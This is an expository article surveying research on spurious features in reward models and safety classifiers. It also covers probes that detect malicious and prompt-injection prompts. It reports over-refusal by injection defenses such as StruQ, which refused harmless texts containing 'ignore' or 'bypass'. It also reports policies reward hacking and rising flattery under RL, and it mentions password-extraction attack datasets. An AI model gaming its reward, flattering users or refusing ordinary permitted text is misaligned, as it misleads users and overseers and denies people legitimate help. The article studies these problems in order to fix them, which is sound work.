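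On GSM8K questions, DeBERTa's accuracy differed by 37.2 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last, and Skywork-Llama-8B's differed by 24.3. The effect varied a lot, and Skywork-Llama-8B's gap on MMLU was only 1.8 points. DeBERTa did better when the correct answer came last, while the other models generally did better when it came first.

Another test added the user's opinion to the prompt ("I think the answer is X"). It used only questions for which the reward model had ranked the correct answer highest without the opinion. When the user suggested an incorrect answer, the models favored it between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. A user's opinion can be a reasonable clue, but less so when the model already ranked the correct answer highest.

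Fein and colleagues also report that reward models favor the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 responses, they compared the probability under one language model with the median for nine others, then correlated the result with the reward. The correlations were generally weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

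This is weaker evidence than the other tests because nobody changed the style while keeping the content fixed, so responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B may have been better. The pattern also isn't explained well by the idea that reward models favor the styles of related models. Skywork-Qwen-8B is built on Qwen3-8B, but its scores correlated more strongly with the style of Llama-3.1-8B (0.17) than with that of Qwen3-8B (0.06).

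### Removing a direction from the activations

The tests so far change the text and observe the score. Fein and colleagues also changed the models' activations, in four steps:

1. Collect pairs of responses that differ in one feature, such as hedged and direct versions of the same answers.
2. For each response, record h, the list of activations that the reward head is about to read.
3. Subtract the average h of the direct responses from the average h of the hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p.
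4. When scoring a new response, remove the part of h that lies along p:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p.

Here p · h measures how much of the feature the activations contain, and α sets how much of it to remove. In most experiments, the researchers used α = 1, which removes all of it.

If the reward head is linear with weights w, the score changes by −α(p · h)(w · p). For example, if p · h is 3 and w · p is 0.5, full removal (α = 1) lowers the score by 1.5 points. If w · p is zero, removing the feature doesn't change the score, however clearly the activations represent it, so the method tests whether the score relies on the feature.

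Removing the hedging direction almost eliminated the penalty for hedging, cutting the average loss from 22.6 points to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. The models' responses to hedging also became more sensible. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now preferred the direct version of a correct answer 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 33.7% of the time when it hadn't.

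Removing the length direction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on wordy solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, but lowered DeBERTa's from 83.7% to 46.6%, about what DeBERTa scored without help from length. Answer-order bias was harder to remove. In the multiple-choice version of the test, removal greatly reduced this bias in DeBERTa but left it unchanged in Skywork-Llama-8B.

The method did not work well for agreement with the user. On one set of questions, removing the direction for agreement from Skywork-Qwen-8B reduced agreement with incorrect suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model had been wrong on its own and the user suggested the correct answer, agreement fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The two kinds of agreement seem to share a direction, so removing one also removes the other. The researchers did not apply the method to model-specific style, which they argue is too entangled with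 content for a single direction to capture.

To check this division, they trained a linear probe for each feature, removed the direction it used, and trained a second probe. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the first probe scored 0.996 and the second 0.509, where 0.5 is chance, so one direction held nearly all the linearly detectable information. Probes for distinguishing good from bad agreement scored only 0.49 to 0.77 even before a direction was removed. But the division between simple and complex biases isn't sharp, because removing one direction also brought the probe's score for style close to chance in four of the five models.

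These interventions add to a behavioral test by showing that the score depends on a particular part of the activations, and that the model's judgment of correctness is largely separate from that part. Removing the directions for length, hedging and order together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The hedging direction also applied to ordinary text. In 257 pairs of RewardBench2 responses where removing it changed the preferred response, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response as more uncertain (3.3 versus 2.4 on a ten-point scale). This makes it less likely that the direction detects only a particular opening phrase.

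### Which of these features are irrelevant

The order of the options has no bearing on the quality of an answer. The other features are harder to classify.

Extra words are irrelevant if they only repeat a correct solution, but they can also add a useful explanation or make an answer tedious to read. Fein and colleagues therefore allow a reward model to consider length, as long as wordiness alone doesn't make it prefer an incorrect answer.

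Hedging is informative when it matches the writer's uncertainty, so counterfactual invariance to hedging would be the wrong goal. A reward model that ignored hedging would give a false statement the same score whether the writer expressed doubt or complete confidence.

In another experiment, a correction helped one reward model but harmed a second by removing too much. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the level each model preferred and whether it had picked the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions from Skywork-Qwen-8B raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. The same correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, while removing half as much left it at 0.35. The directions apparently contained mostly useful information in Skywork-Llama-8B but a bias in Skywork-Qwen-8B.

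### How training finds a small bias

When a model picks between two answers, as in the professor-or-nurse test, a small bias rarely changes its choice. A small bias can matter much more in a reward model, because training favors whatever raises the score.

Developers usually train the second model, called the *policy*, to increase its reward without drifting too far from a starting model. For this goal, the ideal policy has a simple form:

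new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose 5% of a model's responses flatter the user, and the reward model gives flattery 0.2 extra points. With β = 0.05, the odds of a flattering response rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If nothing else differs, flattery goes from 5% of responses to 74%. On a benchmark of response pairs, the same 0.2 points could only change the result for pairs whose scores were already that close. Actual training may stop well short of the ideal policy, but it pushes in this direction.

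A reward model's benchmark accuracy may be a poor guide to how well a policy trained with it performs, as an experiment by Yang and colleagues shows. They compared a standard reward model with another type, InfoRM, on pairs of solutions from five mathematics datasets that neither had been trained on. The standard model picked the better solution 83.0% of the time and InfoRM 82.5%. They then used each reward model to train a policy. Before this training, the policy got 80.0% of final answers right on the same datasets. Afterward, it got 83.1% right when trained with the standard model and 49.9% when trained with InfoRM. As training went on, InfoRM's predicted rewards and the policy's actual accuracy diverged widely, which is a typical sign of *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better.

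A milder way to use a reward model is to generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Fein and colleagues did this with 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem. Removing the length direction raised the accuracy of DeBERTa's choices from 32.8% to 36.4% but changed the newer models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The newer models penalize wordy solutions, but this evidently made little difference when they chose among responses from an ordinary small model. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it changes which responses the policy writes, so it can produce kinds of text that were rare at the start.

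### When correcting one bias strengthens another

If a reward model has several biases, removing one still leaves training pressure on the policy to exploit the rest. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *bias substitution* for cases where a correction shifts this pressure to another irrelevant feature and the policy gets no better, or gets worse.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B with rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. The table compares the trained policies without the penalty and with the largest one:

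| | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. When the researchers trained without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change in both. They ran each setting four times with different random seeds.

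The likely link is hedging. Hedges add words, and reward models already tend to penalize them, so under a length penalty, dropping a hedge raises the reward in two ways. But confidence rose by only 0.04 while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points, and the policy may have lost accuracy for another reason, such as working through less of the question before answering. The experiment shows that correcting for length had harmful side effects, but it is weaker evidence that overconfidence was the main cause.

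Length is also linked to agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A reward that favors short responses might therefore encourage models to side with the user, although agreement with users did not change significantly in the training experiment.

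A benchmark may not reveal bias substitution, because it scores a fixed set of responses while training produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the benchmark uses perfect quality ratings. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and benchmark results, which differ only in the policy's starting point. The correction succeeds in one case. In the other three, it improves quality but strengthens another bias, replaces one bias with another, or overcorrects. The proof uses a simple mathematical setting, so it shows that a benchmark can miss these failures but not how often it does.

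They also retested a published correction for length. It reduced the average correlation between length and reward across a large pool of responses from 0.32 to 0.04, but a policy learns by comparing responses to the *same* prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models favored shorter responses after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. The method of Fein and colleagues did better. When the researchers used corrected scores to choose among 64 responses, the choices beat those made with the original scores for four of the five reward models, but won only 46% of comparisons for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

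To detect substitution, developers need to train a policy, or at least select responses, with the corrected scores, then measure both quality and the biases they weren't trying to correct. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of bias correction and found none that reported all of this. Even a study that did could only rule out the biases it measured.

### Style and rankings on RM-Bench

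*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether style can outweigh correctness. Each item has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in several styles. The correct response has the more elaborate formatting in the Easy condition, both have the same formatting in the Normal condition, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate formatting in the Hard condition. In the original study of nearly 40 reward models, even the best struggled to beat chance in the Hard condition.

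Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, report newer results for six reward models built on Llama 3.1. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after a correction that is also called SteerRM:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
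| AllenAI, base version | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| AllenAI, instruct version | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

Before the correction, the six models were within 2.5 points of one another in the Normal condition and almost 20 points apart in the Hard condition. AllenAI's instruct version was the best of the six in the Normal condition but fifth in the Hard condition, while its base version went from last to second. Someone choosing a reward model by its accuracy on equally formatted responses would learn little about how it handles style.

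The instruct version, the same AllenAI-Llama-8B that penalized wordy mathematics solutions, preferred the better-formatted incorrect response more than half the time on RM-Bench. A model can evidently penalize one form of elaboration while rewarding another.

*RM-Bench* reports a strong correlation between a reward model's score on its benchmark and the performance of the policy the model trains. That doesn't hold for every benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, an older benchmark, trained the weakest policy.

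### SteerRM

SteerRM looks for the internal features that respond to formatting. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. People can often interpret these features. One of them, for example, responds to the asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown, a common formatting language. The method has three steps:

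1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 responses with Markdown formatting and makes a copy of each with only the formatting removed.
2. The reward model reads both versions. The researchers find the ten features whose activity rises most strongly and consistently with formatting.
3. When the reward model scores a new response, they set those ten features to zero and rebuild the activations from the rest.

This doesn't require retraining the reward model. On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points in the Hard condition, fell by 5.1 in the Easy condition, and fell by 1.0 in the Normal condition. The drop in the Easy condition is expected, since formatting had been helping the models there. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, which measures the influence of style, shrank from about 42 points to 30 on average across the six models, so the correction removed less than a third of it. The rest may come from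 other aspects of style, such as length.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, without an autoencoder. Accuracy in the Normal condition fell to between 46% and 61%. In two models, accuracy dropped to about 20% in the Easy condition and rose to about 81% in the Hard condition, so the bias had reversed. Sun and colleagues conclude that correcting the bias effectively requires an autoencoder.

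That conclusion is too strong, because Fein and colleagues corrected hedging well without one. Their projection removes only as much of a direction as a response contains. The method that failed here subtracts the same amount from every response at several layers, including from plain responses. The two methods were also tested on different features, so a fair comparison would apply projection to Markdown.

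### CausalRM

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, changes how the reward model learns and works without anyone naming the bias in advance. It splits the activations into two parts, and the reward head uses only one of them. A penalty limits how much information that part can hold. The researchers train a second head to predict people's preferences from the other part, and train the split to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original activations.

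In the most informative test, the researchers planted a shortcut in the training data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. If they chose the responses independently, 64% of pairs had the phrase only in the preferred response, and 4% had it only in the rejected one. A reward model that used nothing else would learn to score responses with the phrase about 2.8 points higher, which is ln(0.64 / 0.04). In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected responses, so it didn't help predict which one was preferred.

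The standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than a version trained and tested on normal data, while the same comparison for CausalRM showed a drop of 1.7 points. Because the researchers created the correlation themselves, this is strong evidence that the standard model had learned a shortcut.

It is less clear why CausalRM resisted the phrase. The phrase predicted preferences in the training data, and the method encourages whatever predicts preferences to be kept in the part passed to the reward head. Limiting the information in that part may have helped, but nothing in the objective identifies the phrase as irrelevant.

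CausalRM also improved the policies. On the five mathematics datasets that the reward models had not seen in training, the policy trained with CausalRM got 89.6% of answers right, compared with 83.1% for the policy trained with the standard reward model and 88.5% for the best alternative. Sun and colleagues tested SteerRM only on fixed benchmarks, so it isn't known whether a policy trained with it would improve or exploit another bias.

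## Safety classifiers that respond to surface wording

Like a reward model, a safety classifier can learn to respond to a feature that merely accompanies the right label in its training data. This can cause *false alarms*, where it flags harmless text, and *misses*, where it lets harmful text through. Much of the early research was on false alarms in classifiers that detect abusive online comments.

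### Identity terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. It was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which human raters had labeled toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

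In a held-out sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same share of the training comments were toxic, then about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The last column of the table applies this calculation to other words. The results are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Toxic share of comments with the word |
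|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that toxicity classifiers labeled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. The sentences differ by only one word, so that word accounts for the different labels.

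To reduce the false alarms, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the most affected words harmlessly. They also trained a control classifier with 4,620 random passages, to check whether any extra data would help. They tested both on 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates, such as "I hate all ___" and "___ people are just like everyone else". For each term, they measured how far its false-alarm rate was from the overall rate, then added up these gaps. The targeted passages lowered the total by 29%, while the random ones raised it by 5%. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

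Correcting the imbalance helped and adding the same amount of other text did not, which is strong evidence that the imbalance caused part of the problem. But most of the variation between terms remained after the correction.

### Dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a similar bias against African American English. They trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that annotators had labeled as hate speech, offensive, or neither. It wrongly classified 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what the researchers call white-aligned English.

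Yet the classifier's overall accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. Annotators had probably labeled most of those tweets offensive, so a classifier could reach high accuracy by marking nearly all of them offensive.

A classifier trained on a second dataset wrongly classified 26.0% of African American English tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets. It also missed 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labeled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of the African American English ones. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and every classifier predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English.

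The two groups of tweets in these comparisons may differ in topic and tone as well as dialect. Sap and colleagues give some closer comparisons. Perspective, a public tool for scoring toxicity, scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%.

Some of the bias was in the labels. Sap and colleagues asked new annotators whether African American English tweets could offend anyone. When the instructions didn't mention the dialect, 42.5% of the answers were "yes", but this fell to 33.1% when they did. If the original annotators also misread harmless tweets as offensive, the 46.3% figure is probably too low, because the classifier is scored as correct whenever it repeats their mistake.

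### Trigger words in prompts

Safety classifiers for chatbots can make the same kind of mistake with words such as "kill". *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) reports that current classifiers often rely too much on keywords that were merely correlated with a label in training, and that they do significantly worse when the keywords change. The explanation in *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) for safety training is similar to the one for Waterbirds. A model learns a word like "exploit" more easily than harmful intent, and once the word predicts most of the labels, the training signal for learning intent weakens.

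Researchers often use XSTest to check whether safety classifiers respond to surface wording. It contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Results vary widely between systems. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, flagged only 4.8% of the harmless prompts.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found much higher rates on a different test of two defenses that train a language model to resist malicious instructions. The test used 61 harmless texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" or "bypass". A model with the StruQ defense refused 70% to 71% of them, including documentation that began "To ignore whitespace differences in git diff". A model with the SecAlign defense refused 3% to 7% of general texts but 45% to 65% of texts about security. It had apparently learned a narrower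 shortcut that depended on a trigger word appearing with security vocabulary.

How a safety classifier treats a word may depend more on the word's harmless uses in the training data than on how offensive it is. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, discuss results from HateCheck, a 2021 test suite that uses the same words in hateful and harmless sentences, such as "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights". The four models tested correctly classified only 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the models had seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but few slurs used in solidarity.

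Safety classifiers can react to figurative language. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard that flagged figurative uses of "punish" and "burn it down", which were clear errors. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a detector that reads a model's internal activations reacted to a request for synonyms "that I can murder in my essay's opening paragraph". But some apparent false alarms are mistakes in the benchmark. The guard in *GLiGuard* also flagged prompts about covert poisoning and lethal methods that the benchmarks had labeled safe, and those flags were defensible.

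Generative classifiers, which did better than ordinary ones on Waterbirds, may also help here. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard that estimates how probable the whole text is under the label "unsafe" and under the label "safe". Its score is

log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe),

and it flags the text if the score is positive. An alarming phrase still counts, but so does everything around it. Lek and colleagues report fewer false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming cues than ordinary guards produced. The method still depends on its training data, because a word that appeared only in unsafe examples would push the score toward "unsafe" wherever it occurred.

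### A label imbalance in guard training data

Many guards also judge a chatbot's responses. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited two datasets that developers use to train such guards. The table counts the responses to harmful prompts:

| Response | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
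| Complies | Harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

The imbalance fits how developers often build these datasets. They get harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without that training.

A rule that labeled every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would be right for 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. The rule is a shortcut, because a response can contain refusal language and still be harmful. Guards trained on these datasets missed some harmful responses because of refusal language, as the imbalance in the training data would predict.

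Any extra sentence might change a guard's verdict, so Feng and colleagues also tested neutral sentences, such as one about the capital of France. They used equal numbers of refusal phrases and neutral sentences, so neither kind had more chances to change a verdict. In all three guards trained on the audited datasets, refusal phrases had a larger effect than neutral sentences, by at least 10 percentage points.

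Two other guards were trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which offer other help, explain the potential harm or change the subject instead of simply refusing. For these guards, the effects of adding refusal language and adding neutral sentences differed by at most 1.4 points. Without the neutral sentences for comparison, these guards would have seemed to have a weak form of the shortcut, even though adding any sentence could have caused most of the changes.

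This comparison supports the idea that the imbalance produces the shortcut, but the five guards also differ in other ways. The retraining experiment by Dixon and colleagues is better evidence of a cause. A similar experiment here would train the same guard with and without the more varied safe responses.

The guards might also have mistaken the whole response for a refusal, which would make a harmless verdict reasonable. Five of the guards that Feng and colleagues tested also label whether a response is a refusal. Depending on the guard, 35% to 81% of the changed harm verdicts occurred without a change in the refusal label. This suggests that refusal language often affected the harm verdict directly.

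### Switching off the shortcut

Feng and colleagues then searched seven guards for the internal components responsible for the shortcut errors. For each guard, they used an optimization procedure to find a small set of attention heads and neurons that could reproduce the errors, while the remaining components preserved the guard's normal output. They then switched off this set, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the components.

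On the main test, this reduced the errors by 79% on average. In the five guards that report refusals, the F1 score for recognizing real refusals changed by at most 2.1 points. So the guards seem to use partly different components to recognize a refusal and to treat refusal language as proof of harmlessness.

Part of the improvement may come from guards flagging all responses more readily. On the main test set, the share of harmful responses they caught rose from 72% to 77% on average while F1 stayed about the same, which implies more false alarms. On a second dataset, though, F1 rose as well, from 76.7 to 79.2.

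Suppressing the wrong components can also make a guard look robust when it no longer works. In one guard, switching off only neurons nearly eliminated the shortcut errors, but the guard then caught just 30% of harmful responses.

### How UNMASK searches for shortcuts

An audit like this one starts with a particular cue in mind. *UNMASK* looks for cues automatically and then tests whether a classifier relies on them. The second step is necessary because an imbalance in the data only creates the opportunity for a shortcut, as *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) points out about tests of guards for AI agents. The method has four main steps:

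1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface cues. It writes each cue as a short program that answers yes or no, such as whether a comment contains "idiot" or "stupid".
2. The researchers run these programs on the training texts and keep the cues that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. They look at texts that contain the cue but have a different label from the one it predicts, and check whether the classifier chooses the predicted label unusually often.
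4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the cue without changing the correct label, and another language model checks the rewrites. The researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

Here is the third step with invented numbers. Suppose religious words predict the label "toxic", and a classifier judges 500 *harmless* comments:

| | Harmless comments | Called toxic | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
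| With a religious word | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Without one | 400 | 16 | 4% |

The classifier makes this mistake 14 percentage points more often when a religious word is present. That gap is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison leaves out toxic comments for the same reason that a fair test on Waterbirds compares birds of the same type. If religious words are more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones, even a perfect classifier will label comments with those words toxic more often than comments without them.

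The gap between 18% and 4% doesn't prove that the classifier relies on religious words, because comments about religion might also be longer or angrier. The rewritten texts in the fourth step help rule out these other explanations because they change the cue but keep most of the comment the same.

The researchers applied the method to online comments using BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models. GPT-4o made 1,695 suggestions, which yielded 223 distinct, working cues. The researchers kept the top ten, six of which named identity groups. In BERT, removing religious words lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing terms for sexual orientation lowered it by 49. These figures may overstate the effect of each cue, because GPT-4o removed several cues at once when a comment contained more than one.

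The method also tested the pairing of words like "always" and "never" in natural language inference. This cue had the highest odds ratio, but the fourth step did not confirm that either model relied on it. The models may well rely on it too, because that test had only 27 pairs of original and rewritten texts, and the average drop of 7.4 points was about as large as for some cues that passed.

### When wording is legitimate evidence

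Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect among the ten cues in online comments. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. One reviewer found that 49 of 50 rewritten comments kept their correct label, but a comment can become milder and still be toxic, in which case some drop in the probability would be reasonable.

In reviews, by contrast, words such as "excellent" strongly predicted a positive label, but removing them changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average. *UNMASK* interprets this as evidence that the model had learned to ignore these words. However, the rewritten reviews were still positive, so the model may have used these words when they were present and had enough other evidence without them.

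A word is useful evidence when the rest of the text leaves its meaning unclear. If a classifier had only the word "gay" from a comment, the Wikipedia data would justify a higher toxicity score. But the full sentence "I am a gay man" is clearly not toxic, so the word should not raise its score. Similarly, refusal language is good evidence that a response is harmless when the response really is a refusal, so a guard should recognize refusals but still check the rest of the text.

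Sometimes even the full text of a message is not enough to tell whether it is harmful. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which may be part of grooming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, or about a surprise present if an older sibling sends it. A classifier given only the message has to score both cases the same, and retraining it on messages alone would not fix that.

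### The costs of false alarms and misses

Suppose a classifier could estimate the probability p that a text is harmful. Flagging the text costs (1 − p) × F on average, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through costs p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the classifier should flag anything with a probability above 10%.

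False alarms can outnumber correct flags when harmful text is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them while flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag 900 harmful messages and 1,980 harmless ones. False alarms also accumulate when an AI agent works through many steps. If each harmless step has an independent 2% chance of being flagged, and any flag stops the task, about 18% of harmless ten-step tasks would fail.

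Existing guard models differ widely in how they balance wrongly flagging safe content against missing unsafe content. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them and found that LlamaGuard-2 and the ShieldGemma models had much higher false positive rates than false negative rates.

Changing the threshold can't remove a shortcut, because the shortcut distorts the probabilities to which the threshold is applied. If a classifier overestimates the toxicity of a dialect, raising the threshold for that dialect reduces false alarms but also lets through more abuse written in it. Sabadin and colleagues therefore argue for measuring false alarms and misses together. They tested five systems in eleven languages and found that when they counted only false alarms, a language that a system handled poorly could look the most fairly treated, because a classifier that rarely flags anything in a language will rarely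 flag harmless text in it.

Correcting a bias against identity terms can involve the same trade-off. When one of the correction methods tested with *UNMASK* used nine of the ten discovered cues instead of a list of insults, it made fewer mistakes on harmless comments that mentioned identity groups. But it missed more toxic comments for all eight identities tested.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on what happens to flagged text. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a website deletes comments with high toxicity scores, a classifier biased against the word "gay" makes it harder to discuss topics where the word naturally comes up. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word may appear sooner than others.

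## Activation monitors and model judges

Safety classifiers that read text can mistake an alarming word for harmful intent. Developers also use probes that read a model's internal activations, and general-purpose language models that judge other models' outputs. Many of these detectors depend on wording too, even though a large model has already processed the meaning of the text.

### How a probe learns to flag prompts

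Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts, such as requests for help with crimes or instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI agent. The procedure is simple:

1. Run each labeled prompt through a language model and record h, the activations at one layer for the last token of the user's message. In Llama-3.1-8B this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Find weights w and a constant b that make the score w · h + b high for malicious prompts and low for harmless ones.
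3. Compute the score for each new prompt and flag the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

A probe trained to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones can use any feature that separates them in the training data. Fomin's benchmark combines 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. He merges two of the datasets for most tests, which leaves 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can label the prompts in those eleven correctly just by identifying which dataset they came from.

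One of the malicious datasets, Mosscap, consists of attempts to extract a password. Every prompt begins with the same system message, which tells the model to keep the password "LIGHTHOUSE" secret. A probe could label every prompt correctly by detecting that message, but it would also flag a harmless question that followed the same message.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

An ordinary test holds back some prompts from each dataset, so the probe's training data includes similar prompts. Fomin instead trained a probe on every dataset but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

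He measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one (guessing would give 0.5). On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The table gives accuracy on the six datasets that have official test sets:

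| Dataset | Share malicious | Other prompts from it in training | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (company emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron result may show that the probe learned a shortcut, associating emails in general with malicious instructions. Two of the other datasets contain many emails with such instructions, so when Enron was left out of training, most of the remaining emails were probably malicious. The probe then flagged 17% of Enron's harmless emails.

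Recognizing the dataset can't be the whole explanation, though. Half of Jayavibhav's prompts are malicious, so knowing that a prompt came from that dataset doesn't help classify it, yet accuracy still fell by 25 points. The probe may have learned how that dataset's attacks are usually phrased, or what its creators counted as malicious.

Part of the gap may have causes other than shortcuts. Leaving Mosscap out of training also removes nearly all the examples of password extraction, so a probe could do worse simply because it was trained on so few attacks of that kind. The pooled AUC also compares scores from different probes, one for each held-out dataset, and those scores may not be on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another.

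### Finding the shortcut features

To see which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin trained a probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that SteerRM uses to split activations into more interpretable features. For each feature j, he compared its weight in the full probe, w_j, with its weight when dataset i was missing, w_j^(−i). The feature's *retention* is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

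r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. If its weight never falls below 1.8 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.9, and it probably helps with many datasets. If leaving out one dataset lowers the weight to 0.1, its retention is 0.05. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts (28%), as were 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%).

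A simpler check is to compare how often a feature is active on malicious and harmless prompts. Eight of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were less than 1.5 times as common on malicious prompts, so this check would have raised doubts about them. The other six would have passed. An invented example shows how that can happen:

| | Prompts | Feature active | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, dataset A | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
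| Malicious, other datasets | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Harmless | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |

The feature looks like a good sign of malice only when dataset A is included. Over all the data, it is active on 33% of malicious prompts and 10% of harmless ones, but without dataset A it is *less* common on malicious prompts than on harmless ones. The simple check would also have cast doubt on 13 features that kept most of their weight whichever dataset was left out.

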